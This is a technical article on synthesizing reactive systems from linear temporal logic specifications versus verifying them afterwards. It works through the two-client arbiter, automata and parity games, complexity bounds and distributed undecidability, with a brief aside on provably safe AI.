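# Correct-by-construction synthesis from specifications as an alternative to verifying systems afterwards

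## Checking a finished system and building one from its specification

Engineers can produce a computer system that provably does what it should in two ways. They can build the system first and then try to prove it correct, or they can write down in logic exactly what it must do and have an algorithm construct a system that is guaranteed to do it. The second approach is called synthesis, and its appeal is that nobody has to look for bugs in the design afterwards. It is less obvious what work synthesis requires instead, and whether it reduces the total.

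Post hoc verification and synthesis both start from a specification, a formal statement in logic of what a system must and must not do. The implementation is the circuit, program, controller or plan that has to satisfy it. Post hoc verification proves that an existing implementation satisfies its specification. *Natural Synthesis* (2026), a paper on generating hardware designs, distinguishes testing, which looks at sampled executions, from formal verification, which proves something about all of them. Model checking is a form of verification that runs automatically and covers every reachable behaviour of the system. If some behaviour breaks the specification, the model checker returns it as a counterexample. Synthesis constructs the implementation automatically from the specification. Its output is correct by construction, meaning that the algorithm's method of building it guarantees that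 it satisfies the specification, so the result needs no separate check.

Much of the theory concerns reactive systems, which respond to inputs indefinitely. A sorting program reads a list, computes and stops, so one can specify it by relating its output to its input. An operating system or a bus controller has no final output to specify. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) calls halting "rather an abnormal situation" for such programs. The environment is whatever supplies the inputs, such as other circuits, a user or the traffic around a car. Synthesis treats the environment as an opponent because the designer does not control it and the guarantee has to hold for every sequence of inputs that might arrive.

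### Temporal logic and the two-client arbiter

An execution of a reactive system is an infinite sequence of steps, and each signal is either on or off at each step. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for statements about such sequences. It has the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), and adds operators that refer to time, counted from the current step.

| Operator | Symbol | Letter | What it means at the current step |
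|---|---|---|---|
| next | ○φ | X φ | φ holds at the next step |
| until | φ U ψ | φ U ψ | ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that |
| eventually | ◇φ | F φ | φ holds now or at some later step |
| always | □φ | G φ | φ holds now and at every later step |

Only "next" and "until" are basic temporal operators. The formula ◇φ ("eventually φ") abbreviates "true U φ", and □φ ("always φ") abbreviates ¬◇¬φ, meaning that φ fails at no step. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a response after a billion steps satisfies ◇φ just as an immediate one does.

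The usual small example is an arbiter, a circuit that shares out a resource such as a communication bus between two clients. Client 1 sends a request signal R1 and waits for a grant signal G1, and client 2 does the same with R2 and G2. The environment sets the requests and the arbiter sets the grants. Finkbeiner and Klein (2018), in *Reactive Synthesis*, specify it with three properties:

- Mutual exclusion: □(¬G1 ∨ ¬G2). The two grants are never on at the same step.
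- Response 1: □(R1 → ◇G1). Whenever client 1 makes a request, a grant to client 1 comes then or later.
- Response 2: □(R2 → ◇G2). The same for client 2.

An implementation here is a finite-state machine, with a finite set of states, a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the inputs, and a rule for the outputs. Many machines satisfy the three properties. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* gives one with five states that a careful engineer might draw. It has an idle state, two states that grant one client while the other is not waiting, and two that grant one client while recording that the other still has an open request. This arbiter answers every request with a later grant and otherwise grants nothing.

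Finkbeiner and Klein also give an arbiter with only two states, one that grants the bus to client 1 and one that grants it to client 2. It starts with client 1, moves to client 2 when R2 arrives, and moves back when R1 arrives. Every request gets its grant in the same step or the next one, and the two grants never coincide, so all three properties hold. But this arbiter grants the bus to client 1 at the start, when nobody has asked for it. Finkbeiner points out that an arbiter could even ignore the requests, grant the bus to each client in turn forever, and still satisfy the specification.

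Is that a defect? It depends on what the designer wanted, and the three formulas leave the matter open. A designer who minds has to add a property. Dimitrova (2025), in *Synthesis of Infinite-State Reactive Systems (Part 1)*, writes it, for each client with request r and grant g, as

¬(¬r U (¬r ∧ g)) ∧ ¬◇(g ∧ ○(¬r U (¬r ∧ g))).

The left half forbids a grant before the client's first request, and the right half forbids any later grant without a new request since the previous one. With this addition, the two-state arbiter and the alternating one both fail the specification. The new requirement is much harder to read than "never both grants at once", and harder to write correctly, though the idea is just as simple.

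### Safety, liveness and what no system can do

Mutual exclusion is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens, while response is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) made this distinction exact by treating a property as a set of infinite executions. A property is a safety property if every execution outside the set has a finite beginning with no continuation in the set. Once both grants have been on together, for example, nothing the arbiter does later can make the execution satisfy mutual exclusion. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation in the set. However long client 1 has waited, the grant could still come at the next step.

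Observing a system for a finite time cannot refute a liveness property. A counterexample to "every request eventually gets a grant" must be an infinite execution. For a finite-state machine, a model checker can show such an execution as a loop that the machine can repeat forever without granting the request.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L be the set of all executions except those in S but not in P. The intersection of S and L is P, and L is a liveness property. For example, "φ until ψ" is the intersection of a safety property (φ does not fail before ψ happens) and a liveness property (ψ eventually happens). A useful specification nearly always needs both kinds. If the arbiter's specification lacked its two response properties,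 a circuit that never grants anything would satisfy it.

How would a model checker deal with the two-state arbiter? It starts from the negation of the specification,

◇(G1 ∧ G2) ∨ ◇(R1 ∧ □¬G1) ∨ ◇(R2 ∧ □¬G2),

which describes everything that could go wrong: both grants on at once, or a request after which the grant never comes. The model checker turns this formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the faulty executions, combines the automaton with the arbiter into a single graph, and searches the graph for an infinite path that the automaton accepts. In the case of the two-state arbiter the only infinite paths are those on which the arbiter stays with one client, or swaps back and forth, while the automaton waits in its starting state for a fault. The automaton accepts none of them, so the arbiter is correct.

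Synthesis starts from the formulas and must determine whether any machine satisfies them. A specification is realizable if some implementation satisfies it whatever the environment does, which is a stronger condition than satisfiability. Dimitrova's example keeps mutual exclusion but requires each grant at the step right after the request (□(R1 → ○G1), and likewise for client 2). This is satisfiable, since it can be met in executions where the two clients never make requests at the same time. But the arbiter cannot prevent simultaneous requests, and when they occur it must either grant both or fail one, so the specification is unrealizable. A specification is also unrealizable if an output has to anticipate inputs that have not arrived, since only a clairvoyant circuit could produce it (Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*).

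### From Church's problem to synthesis from temporal logic

In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church posed the problem: given a requirement on a circuit, written in a suitable logic, find a circuit that satisfies it or determine that none exists (quoted in Thomas, 2008, *Optimizing Winning Strategies in Regular Infinite Games*). Büchi and Landweber solved it in 1969 by treating it as an infinite game. At every step the environment picks the inputs and the system picks the outputs, and the system wins if the resulting sequence satisfies the requirement. They proved that one player always has a winning strategy, that an algorithm can determine which player, and that a finite-state machine can carry out the strategy. This settled the question in theory, but the method was impractical because Church's logic was so expressive that translating a formula into an automaton could take a tower of exponentials.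 Finkbeiner recalls that Larry Stockmeyer, in his 1974 thesis, thought any search for an efficient algorithm "foredoomed". Pnueli's 1977 paper introduced temporal logic as a language for programs that do not terminate. According to the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, in *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*, it had only "always" and "eventually" at first, and "next" and "until" came later. The earliest attempts at synthesis from temporal logic, around 1981, treated every satisfiable specification as realizable, which works only if the environment cooperates. Pnueli and Rosner (1989), in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, addressed synthesis from linear temporal logic (LTL) with a hostile environment, where the worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the length of the specification.

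### The complaint against checking afterwards

Model checking became an industrial technique, especially for hardware, while synthesis did so only in places, if at all. People kept returning to synthesis because of a long-standing complaint about verification, which *The Siren Song of Temporal Synthesis* (Vardi, 2018) summarises. Verification starts only once the design exists, after money and effort have gone into it. Designs invariably contain errors, so in practice the verifier finds an error, the designer repairs it, the verifier finds another, and verification becomes part of debugging. Pnueli opened his 2006 talk by asking, "Why verify, if we can automatically synthesize a program which is correct by construction?"

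The complaint is fair, since a model checker can show a designer exactly how the circuit fails and still leave the whole repair to the designer. A synthesis tool can also establish, before anyone has designed anything, that the requirements contradict each other or that no circuit could meet them all. A team that verifies afterwards may spend months trying to fix an implementation that can never meet them. But the complaint is about when verification happens and who does the repairs, and it does not establish that synthesis reduces the total work. Vardi's title suggests how he regards the promise of synthesis, and his talk covered the research programme's failures as well as its successes.

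If the difficulty of proving AI systems safe grows faster than their capabilities, each generation will be further from being provably safe than the last. Building only systems that come with a proof seems to avoid this problem, and *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that it is the only way to guarantee safe and controlled artificial general intelligence.

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that in scientific work, a better generator lets one person produce many more plausible results with little extra effort, while a better verifier still has to check them one at a time. The argument applies only partly to formal proof, because a computer can easily check a formal proof but not most scientific claims. *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope* (2025) argues that verification succeeds in practice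 by narrowing the problem, so complete guarantees are available only for systems that operate in tightly bounded worlds. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, acknowledges that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier AI systems behave, and lists synthesis of verifiable programs among the directions worth pursuing.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. Its evidence is an AI-assisted research and engineering project in which a small trusted program checked every mathematical claim and the researchers measured the costs. The paper concludes that, at the speed AI works, machine verification is essential to productivity rather than an overhead, because the output is not usable without it. This conflicts with the pessimists less than it seems to, because every claim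 in that project had a formal statement that a machine could check. Nobody has a formal statement of what it would mean for a general-purpose AI model to be safe, so the ease of checking proofs does not help there yet.

### Five places where cost can fall

Comparing synthesis with post hoc verification on a single measure, such as running time, is therefore misleading. The work can lie in writing the specification, modelling the environment, constructing the implementation, or checking it, and designs that the specification cannot express may be lost.

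Both routes need a specification, but synthesis depends on it more. A person who designs an arbiter by hand would not think of granting the bus to clients who never asked for it, and so covers a gap in the formulas without noticing. A synthesis algorithm may return any machine that satisfies the formulas. Some tasks are too hard to specify at all. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) ask whether AI systems could have a correct-by-construction design process. They question what a specification would even look like for the module in a self-driving car that tells people from other objects. They suggest specifying the whole car instead, with the easily written requirement that it keep a minimum distance from every object while moving.

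The environment must be described as well. In Pnueli's 2006 version of the arbiter, a client keeps the resource until it chooses to release it. His algorithm finds this specification unrealizable, because a client that never releases the resource prevents the other from ever getting it. The solution is to add an assumption, which states what the specification takes for granted about the environment. In this case, the assumption is that clients eventually release what they hold. The arbiter's guarantee, which is what the system must deliver under that assumption, is only as reliable as the assumption itself. This is not a serious concern for a hardware bus, but for rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even list the variables that matter. If the traffic is allowed to behave in any way at all, a verifier will report many spurious errors, and in synthesis the specification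 can become unrealizable.

The two approaches differ most visibly in who constructs the system. In post hoc verification, people design and repair it, whereas in synthesis an algorithm does this work, which can require an enormous amount of computation. Synthesis should remove the need for a separate check, provided one trusts the tool. When the requirements change, much of the proof work in post hoc verification has to start again. Synthesis also has to be rerun, but this takes machine time rather than a designer's time.

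The last drawback is that insisting on formal guarantees rules out every design whose purpose or workings nobody can express in the required language. This is easy to overlook because it doesn't add any work. *The Singapore Consensus* acknowledges the problem in its own proposal to distil what a machine-learning system has learned into formally verified code, which it says is also a form of capability reduction. Its example is a physicist who could program a rocket-steering algorithm she had discovered, but could not program the image processing by which she recognises her mother.

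## How a temporal specification becomes a controller, and why it can take doubly exponential time

For any specification in linear temporal logic (LTL), a fixed procedure either constructs a machine that satisfies it or establishes that none exists. The procedure translates the formula into an automaton, turns the automaton into a game between the system and its environment, and determines which side can win. If the system can win, the procedure converts its winning strategy into a machine. The game for the two-client arbiter has a few dozen positions, but some formulas not much longer than the arbiter's lead to machines with more states than any computer could list.

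### Why the environment has to be an opponent

According to Pnueli, Pierre Wolper and Allen Emerson made the attempts of around 1981 that treated every satisfiable specification as realizable. Each used his own kind of temporal logic, tested the formula for satisfiability and, if the test succeeded, extracted a program from the model, the graph of states that the test produces as evidence.

This works for a program without inputs. Vardi gives the example of a signal that must be off at the next step whenever it is on, and on at the next step whenever it is off. The model alternates between two states. Nothing outside the program controls the signal, so the model is already a working program.

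The method fails when the system has inputs. Vardi's second example is a printer with two jobs, whose specification is the same as the arbiter's, with jobs in place of requests and printing in place of grants. A satisfiability test may return a model with a single state, in which nobody ever submits a job and nothing ever prints. All the formulas hold, because a requirement to print every submitted job is trivially true if there are no jobs. But the model covers only one of the infinitely many input sequences and doesn't specify what to do when somebody submits a job. Larger models can have the same fault, as Pnueli shows with an arbiter of the kind these methods typically produced.

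Some formulas are satisfiable but unrealizable, so no controller can guarantee them. *Antichains and Compositional Algorithms for LTL Synthesis*, by Filiot, Jin and Raskin, gives the example p U q, where the system controls p and the environment controls q. The system cannot guarantee this formula because the environment can keep q false forever. Under the assumption ◇q, the system can satisfy it by always keeping p true.

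Synthesis treats the environment as an opponent, even when its parts, such as the clients of a bus, are not malicious, because the guarantee covers every input sequence, including the worst one. The two sides of this game move in turn, which determines what each knows at each moment.

### From the formula to an automaton

The procedure starts by translating the formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, a finite graph of states whose transitions are labeled with the signals that are on. A state can have several transitions with the same label, so an infinite sequence of signals may have several runs through the graph. The automaton accepts the sequence if at least one run visits the accepting states infinitely often.

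Each state of the automaton stores a set of subformulas that the rest of the sequence still has to satisfy. A formula of length n has at most about n subformulas, so there are about 2^n such sets. With some bookkeeping, the automaton has 2^O(n) states, meaning at most 2^(cn) for some constant c, and this is the first of the two exponentials.

For the arbiter, the "always" requirements never change, so a state only has to record which promises are open. A request R1 without a grant G1 opens the promise ◇G1, and the next G1 closes it. The same goes for client 2. There are therefore four combinations: neither client is waiting, only client 1 is, only client 2 is, or both are.

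The accepting states still have to rule out promises that stay open forever. One way is to add a pointer to one of the two clients, starting with client 1. If the client under the pointer has no open request, the state is accepting and the pointer moves to the other client at the next step. Otherwise the pointer stays. A run that visits accepting states infinitely often moves the pointer infinitely often, so neither client waits forever. If the pointer gets stuck, the client under it never gets the grant it is waiting for. Four combinations and two pointer positions give eight states. A ninth, non-accepting state handles mutual exclusion. The automaton enters it when both grants are on and never leaves it.

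### Why the automaton must be deterministic

The arbiter's automaton is deterministic, since the current state and the signals determine the next state. The translation does not always produce a deterministic automaton. For example, the natural automaton for ◇□p, "from some point on, p always holds", has two states. It can stay in the first for any number of steps before moving to the second, which is accepting and has no next state if p fails. A sequence satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton can move at some step and then stay in the second state forever. The automaton accepts the sequence if such a step exists, even if identifying it would require knowing the whole future.

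When the automaton is added to a game, the system can lose even if every play satisfies the specification, because no player can see the whole future. Nir Piterman (2022), in lectures also titled *Reactive Synthesis*, gives an example. Suppose p means that a light is on. The light starts on, and the environment may turn it off only once, for a single step, at a time of its choosing. Every play satisfies ◇□p, so the system cannot lose. Now add the automaton and let the system choose when it moves to its second state. If the automaton moves before the light has gone off, the environment turns the light off and the run fails. If the system waits for the light to go off first, the environment leaves it on forever and the run never reaches the accepting state.

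The next step replaces the automaton with a deterministic one. For finite words, the standard construction tracks the set of states that the old automaton could be in. For infinite words this can fail, because no deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise ◇□p. If one could, then after any finite input, repeating p would eventually bring it to an accepting state, because any sequence that ends with p forever satisfies the formula. We could therefore make p false for one step after each such visit, then repeat p until the next one. The automaton would accept the resulting sequence, even though p fails infinitely often and the sequence therefore violates the formula.

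A parity automaton solves this with a richer acceptance condition. Each state has a number, called its colour, and the automaton accepts a run if the smallest colour that occurs infinitely often is even. Two states are enough for ◇□p. The automaton moves to the state with colour 2 when it reads p and to the state with colour 1 when it reads "not p". If p fails infinitely often, the smallest recurring colour is 1 and the automaton rejects. If p fails only finitely often, only colour 2 recurs and the automaton accepts. A deterministic Büchi automaton, such as the arbiter's, is the special case in which accepting states have colour 0 and the others have colour 1.

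Shmuel Safra found an efficient general construction in 1988. Each of its states is a tree of sets that records how the runs descend from one another. A single set of possible states is not enough to distinguish one run that visits accepting states again and again from a succession of different runs that each do so once. By Piterman's figures, an automaton with m states becomes a deterministic parity automaton with on the order of (m!)² states and 2m colours. Since m can be as large as 2^O(n), this second exponential step can produce 2^(2^O(n)) states.

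*Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (2026) notes that no kind of deterministic automaton on infinite words avoids this growth. It also occurs in practice, and Vardi cites an experiment from 2005 in which a nondeterministic automaton with 9 states became a deterministic one with 1,059,057. Filiot and colleagues complain that nobody knows a good compact data structure for large sets of Safra's trees, whereas much of the success of model checking came from handling huge sets of states compactly.

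### The game and its winning region

A deterministic automaton converts directly into a parity game, in which two players, the system and the environment, move a token around a graph forever. In Finkbeiner's version, the system moves first in each step. At an automaton state it chooses the outputs, then the environment chooses the inputs, and the token moves to the state that the automaton reaches on that combination. The system wins if the smallest colour that appears infinitely often is even.

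The arbiter's game has nine positions for the system, one for each automaton state. At each position, the system can choose among four outputs (no grant, G1, G2, or both), which gives 36 positions for the environment and 45 altogether. The environment then has four choices, since each of the two clients may or may not make a request.

Solving the game means finding its winning region, the set of positions from which the system can force a win. The basic operation works backwards from a given set of positions, finding every position from which the system can force the token into that set in one move. If it is the system's turn, at least one move must lead into the set, and if it is the environment's turn, every move must. For a safety requirement, the algorithm starts with all the permitted positions and keeps deleting those from which the system cannot force the token to stay among the remaining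 ones. For a requirement to reach a target, it starts with the target positions and keeps adding positions from which the system can force the token into the set built so far.

The arbiter has to visit colour 0 infinitely often, so the computation needs both operations, one nested inside the other. The inner loop collects all positions from which the system can force a visit to colour 0. The outer loop then discards any colour-0 position from which the system cannot force a return to this collection, and the two steps repeat until nothing changes.

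This finishes quickly on the arbiter. Four of the system's nine positions have colour 0 because the client under the pointer is not waiting. In another four that client is waiting, and the system can grant it the bus, which moves the token to a position of colour 0 in one round whatever requests arrive. These eight positions form the winning region. The ninth is the failure state, which the system avoids by never granting the bus to both clients at once. The starting position is in the winning region, so the specification is realizable. For a parity game with more colours, Piterman's algorithm nests one such loop for each colour.

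If the starting position had been outside the system's winning region, the environment would have a winning strategy, because one of the players can always force a win from any position in a parity game. That strategy would be a concrete way of choosing inputs that defeats every possible implementation.

### From a strategy to a machine

The winner of a parity game never needs to remember how the token reached its current position, so a winning strategy can be a table with one move for each position. This table directly defines a machine whose states are the automaton's states. In each state, the machine outputs the move in the table, then goes to the state the automaton reaches on that output and the incoming inputs.

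Usually there are several winning moves, and the procedure does not rank them. One winning table for the arbiter grants the bus to the client under the pointer if that client is waiting, and otherwise makes no grant. The resulting machine has eight states and never grants the bus without an open request. Another winning table also grants the bus to the client under the pointer if that client is waiting, but otherwise grants it to the other client. From the starting position, this machine alternates between client 2 and client 1, whatever the requests. States that differ only in who is waiting now behave identically, and merging them leaves two. The result is the arbiter that ignores its inputs, which is smaller than the sensible eight-state machine and equally correct by construction.

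| Object | Largest size for a formula of length n | Size for the arbiter |
|---|---|---|
| Nondeterministic Büchi automaton | 2^O(n) states | 9 states, already deterministic |
| Deterministic parity automaton | 2^(2^O(n)) states, 2^O(n) colours | the same 9 states, 2 colours |
| Parity game | 2^(2^O(n)) positions | 45 positions |
| Finite-state machine | 2^(2^O(n)) states | 8 states, or 2 after merging |

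Once the game is built, solving it takes additional time. Solving parity games is a problem in both NP and co-NP, which means that a win and a loss both have short, easily checked proofs. Problems of this kind often turn out to have fast algorithms, but for decades the known algorithms for parity games took exponential time or close to it. In 2017 Cristian Calude and four colleagues found one that runs in quasipolynomial time, a result that the blog Computational Complexity (2024) lists among the notable theorems of recent years. Quasipolynomial means roughly that the exponent grows like a power of the logarithm of the input's size, so such an algorithm is slower than a polynomial one but much faster than an exponential one. *Attractors Is All You Need* (2025) presents a polynomial algorithm, with a running time of order n²(n + m) for n positions and m moves. Almost a year later, however,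 Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions*, still cite quasipolynomial time for parity games, so it is too early to consider the question settled. Their algorithm extends quasipolynomial time to simple stochastic games, in which chance also moves the token.

Even if the game could be solved in time polynomial in its size, synthesis from LTL could still take doubly exponential time in the length of the formula, because the game itself can be that large.

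### A short formula that needs an enormous machine

Even a better procedure could not always find a small machine directly, because for some formulas no small machine exists.

Suppose the environment sends a list of words, each n bits long, and then one more word. The system must answer whether the last word was in the list. Let b be the signal that carries the bits, let s mark the step just before each word in the list, and let q mark the step just before the final word. Write ○^i for "next" repeated i times. The last word was in the list if

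The formula is ◇( s ∧ M1 ∧ M2 ∧ … ∧ Mn ), where Mi is (○^i b ∧ ◇(q ∧ ○^i b)) ∨ (○^i ¬b ∧ ◇(q ∧ ○^i ¬b)).

In words, there is a marker s such that, for each i from 1 to n, the i-th bit after s equals the i-th bit after q. The specification requires the answer signal to be on one step after the final word ends if and only if this formula holds. It must also include the assumption that the environment follows the format and sends q only once. The length of the full specification grows roughly with the square of n.

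If two lists contain different sets of words, any machine that meets the specification must be in different states after reading them, before the final word begins. Some word is in one list but not the other, and if that word comes next, the machine has to answer yes after one list and no after the other. There are 2^n words of n bits and therefore 2^(2^n) sets of such words, so the machine needs at least 2^(2^n) states. That is 256 states for n = 3 and about 4.3 billion for n = 5.

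These numbers are less alarming when expressed as memory. A machine with 2^(2^n) states needs 2^n bits of memory, one for each word that might have occurred. That is 8 bits for n = 3 and 32 bits for n = 5, which fit in a single integer variable. So one of the two exponentials comes from listing states one by one, which no engineer would do. The other remains in any correct implementation, which for n = 40 needs about 137 gigabytes of memory whether a person or an algorithm designed it. Vardi makes this point against the standard objection that synthesis takes too much computation to be practical. If the smallest correct machine has doubly exponentially many states, then design by hand cannot do better in the worst case.

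That is a good answer to the complaint about size, but not to the one about time. The word-list example doesn't rule out a fast way to decide whether a specification is realizable without constructing a machine, because its specification is obviously realizable for every n. Proving that this decision is hard takes a separate argument, which Roni Rosner gave in 1990.

### What "2EXPTIME-complete" means

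LTL realizability is 2EXPTIME-complete. This means that an algorithm can decide within 2^(2^p(n)) steps, for some fixed polynomial p, whether a given LTL formula of length n is realizable, and that every problem solvable within a bound of this form can be translated in polynomial time into a question about whether an LTL formula is realizable. No algorithm can therefore decide all formulas in singly exponential time. Similar claims about NP-complete problems depend on an unproved conjecture, but this one does not, because some problems solvable in doubly exponential time are provably not solvable in singly exponential time.

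Both statements concern the hardest formulas of each length. They don't establish how common those formulas are or whether engineers ever write them, and a long specification may still be easy. The bounds also leave constants unspecified, so they don't give a running time for any particular formula.

Tools have had mixed results. Filiot and colleagues avoided Safra's construction with a method that counts visits to the automaton's bad states and looks for a strategy that never exceeds some limit k. In theory k may have to be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but in all their experiments a limit below 3 was enough to settle whether the specification was realizable. By solving the parts of a specification separately before combining them, they could handle formulas several pages long. Their test cases were benchmarks from an earlier synthesis tool and a case study from an IBM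 tutorial, so the results are evidence about specifications that people write, which are the ones that matter to a designer, rather than about formulas in general. By contrast, the 2005 experiment that turned 9 states into a million shows that the classical procedure can break down on small inputs even if the problem they encode is not especially hard.

Vardi argues that synthesis needs algorithms whose running time blows up only on the hard instances. He draws an analogy with programs that test logical formulas for satisfiability, which routinely solve enormous instances of an NP-complete problem, and with model checkers, which do well on a problem that is also intractable in the worst case. For a long time few people looked for such algorithms. Pnueli, who had proved the doubly exponential bound with Rosner, said in 2006 that the result "doomed synthesis to be considered highly untractable"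 and discouraged research for years. Much of the later progress came from avoiding determinisation, either by searching for small machines first or by restricting the logic, as the fragment GR(1) does.

### Richer logics

In the worst case, synthesis from LTL takes much less computation than synthesis from monadic second-order logic, in which Büchi and Landweber first solved Church's problem. That logic has explicit variables for points in time and for sets of points, with quantifiers over both. The translation into automata follows the structure of the formula. "Or" becomes a union of two automata and "and" an intersection, and each operation increases the size only modestly. An existential quantifier removes a signal from the labels, which generally makes the automaton nondeterministic. Negation requires complementing the automaton, which can make a nondeterministic automaton exponentially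 larger. If a formula alternates negations with quantifiers, the automaton may grow exponentially again at each alternation.

Repeated alternation produces the tower of exponentials, 2^(2^(2^…)), that made Church's logic impractical. The tower's height grows with the formula, so the complexity is non-elementary, meaning that no tower of fixed height bounds it. A tower of five 2s already has 19,729 digits. LTL avoids this growth because it has no quantifiers over sets and one can push its negations inward until they apply only to single signals.

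Even here, the worst case poorly predicts performance in practice. Vardi points out that MONA, a tool for this logic on finite words, solves useful problems despite the non-elementary bound.

### Systems whose parts see different inputs

So far the implementation has been a single machine that sees all the inputs. Finkbeiner notes that LTL synthesis remains 2EXPTIME-complete if the machine sees only some of them. But the difficulty changes in kind when the implementation consists of several machines that observe different things.

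In 1990 Pnueli and Rosner considered two processes, each with its own input from the environment and its own output. Neither sees the other's input or output. They proved that no algorithm, however long it runs, can decide for every LTL formula whether two such processes exist that satisfy it, which makes the problem undecidable.

Their proof turns the halting problem into a synthesis problem. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, whether it ever halts. For a given machine, the specification requires each process, once it receives a start signal, to print the machine's successive configurations (the tape contents, the head's position and the internal state), beginning with the initial one and eventually reaching a halting one. Configurations can be arbitrarily long, so LTL cannot be used to compare each configuration in a printout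 with the one before. But it can be used to compare, symbol by symbol, what the two processes print at the same moment. The specification therefore requires the printouts to be identical if both processes started together. If one started exactly one configuration earlier, the configuration it is printing must be the successor of the one the other is printing.

The environment decides when each of two processes, A and B, starts. *Global Winning Conditions in Synthesis of Distributed Systems with Causal Memory* (2021) explains that neither process has any information about the distance between its own simulation and the other's. Because A may have started earlier, its second configuration must be the successor of B's first. B's first is the initial configuration, so A's second is correct. By the comparison for simultaneous starts, B's second is correct too, and the same argument applies to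 the third and all later configurations. The processes can therefore satisfy every comparison only by printing the machine's true computation. A single process that saw both start signals would know which comparison applied and could print a false computation that passed it.

Two processes can therefore satisfy the specification if and only if the Turing machine halts. An algorithm for distributed synthesis would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

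Later work, described by Finkbeiner, showed that synthesis is undecidable for architectures that contain an information fork and decidable for all others. An information fork is a pair of processes that receive information from the environment in such a way that neither can work out everything the other knows. A pipeline, where each process passes data to the next, has no fork because its processes can be ordered by how much they know. The algorithm eliminates them one at a time, starting with the best informed, and its running time is non-elementary in the number of processes. Synthesis is decidable for a ring of four system processes with messages running both ways, but not for a ring of five. *Symmetric Synthesis* (2017) proves that synthesis remains undecidable in general when the processes must be symmetric, and *Parameterized Synthesis* (2014) extends the undecidability proof to processes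 that run at their own pace and communicate only by passing a token.

Real networks also lose messages. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (2026) shows that synthesis is undecidable if an adversary controls which messages arrive and can reach a point after which every finite pattern of deliveries is still possible. If the adversary is unrestricted, synthesis is undecidable even for safety formulas.

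Some distributed specifications are still easy to satisfy. The arbiter can be split into two processes, each of which sees one client's requests and controls that client's grant. This architecture has an information fork, but if the processes share a clock, they can meet the specification without communicating, with one granting only at even steps and the other only at odd ones. Undecidability rules out a procedure that always finishes with the right answer, but a tool can still try sets of processes in order of size, checking each by ordinary model checking. This search finds a correct set if one exists but may run forever if none does, and the designer can't be sure which is the case while it is still running.

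## Whether synthesis is harder than verification

Synthesis starts from the specification alone, and measured by the specification's length, it is far harder than verification. A model checker takes both a machine of size m and an LTL formula of length n, and the method that Vardi credits to Lichtenstein and Pnueli (1985) needs about m·2^O(n) steps. The time grows exponentially with the length of the formula, which is usually short, but only linearly with the size of the machine, which may be enormous.

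| | Model checking | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Input | a machine of size m and a formula of length n | a formula of length n |
| Complexity | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Time for the standard method | m·2^O(n) | 2^(2^O(n)) |
| Result | a confirmation or a counterexample | a machine, or a proof that none exists |

PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input. Such an algorithm can run for at most exponentially many steps before it repeats an earlier memory state and starts to loop. Some problems in 2EXPTIME provably take longer, so no quick translation can turn every synthesis problem into a model-checking problem.

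### Counting the size of the machine

Finkbeiner and Klein argue that this comparison is unfair. The size of the implementation, m, is explicit in the running time of verification but only implicit in that of synthesis, where a short formula may require a huge machine, as the word-list specification does. A model checker that lists states one by one has to go through all the states of such a machine, just as a synthesis algorithm has to produce them. In the worst case m is 2^(2^O(n)), which makes the verification time, m·2^O(n), doubly exponential too.

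A fairer question is whether some machine of size at most m satisfies the formula, with m counted as part of the input. This version of synthesis is also in PSPACE. An algorithm can model-check the candidate machines one at a time, erasing each before writing the next, so it needs memory for only one candidate and one check.

Synthesis may still take a great deal of time. A machine must specify a next state and a combination of outputs for each state and combination of inputs, so there are (s·2^o)^(s·2^i) possible machines with s states, i input signals and o output signals. The two-client arbiter has two inputs and two outputs, which gives 256 candidates with one state, 16,777,216 with two and about 8.9 trillion with three. Checking any one of them is trivial. Finkbeiner and Klein's objection removes the difference in complexity class, but synthesis still has to search for the machine that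 verification is given.

### Bounded synthesis

Finkbeiner and Klein call an algorithm output-sensitive if its performance depends on the size of the machine it produces as well as on the length of the formula specifying it. Their main example is bounded synthesis, which fixes a number of states, looks for a correct machine within that limit, and raises the limit if there is none. It describes all the candidate machines at once in a propositional formula and passes this to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true and false values that satisfy it.

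Some of the variables in the propositional formula describe the unknown machine, giving its next state and outputs for every state and combination of inputs. The others encode a proof that the machine is correct. This proof uses the same automaton as model checking, the one that accepts exactly the faulty executions. The method doesn't need to make this automaton deterministic, so it avoids Safra's construction.

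To prove the machine correct, the solver must assign a natural number to every pair of a machine state and an automaton state that can occur together. The number can never fall along a transition, and it must rise whenever the transition leaves a pair whose automaton state is accepting. A faulty execution would pass through accepting states infinitely often, so its numbers would rise forever, which is impossible with finitely many pairs. Conversely, if the machine is correct, no loop contains an accepting state, so one can number each pair by the largest count of accepting states on any path leading to it.

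An arbiter that always grants the bus to client 1 cannot be numbered this way. When client 2 makes a request, the automaton can move to an accepting state that stands for "client 2 is waiting", and it can stay there as long as G2 is off. Since this arbiter never turns G2 on, the pair of arbiter state and automaton state leads back to itself, and its number would have to be larger than itself. With a two-state arbiter that switches clients on request, every pair can have the number 0, because the arbiter moves to client 2 as soon as R2 arrives and the grant then leaves the automaton without a next state.

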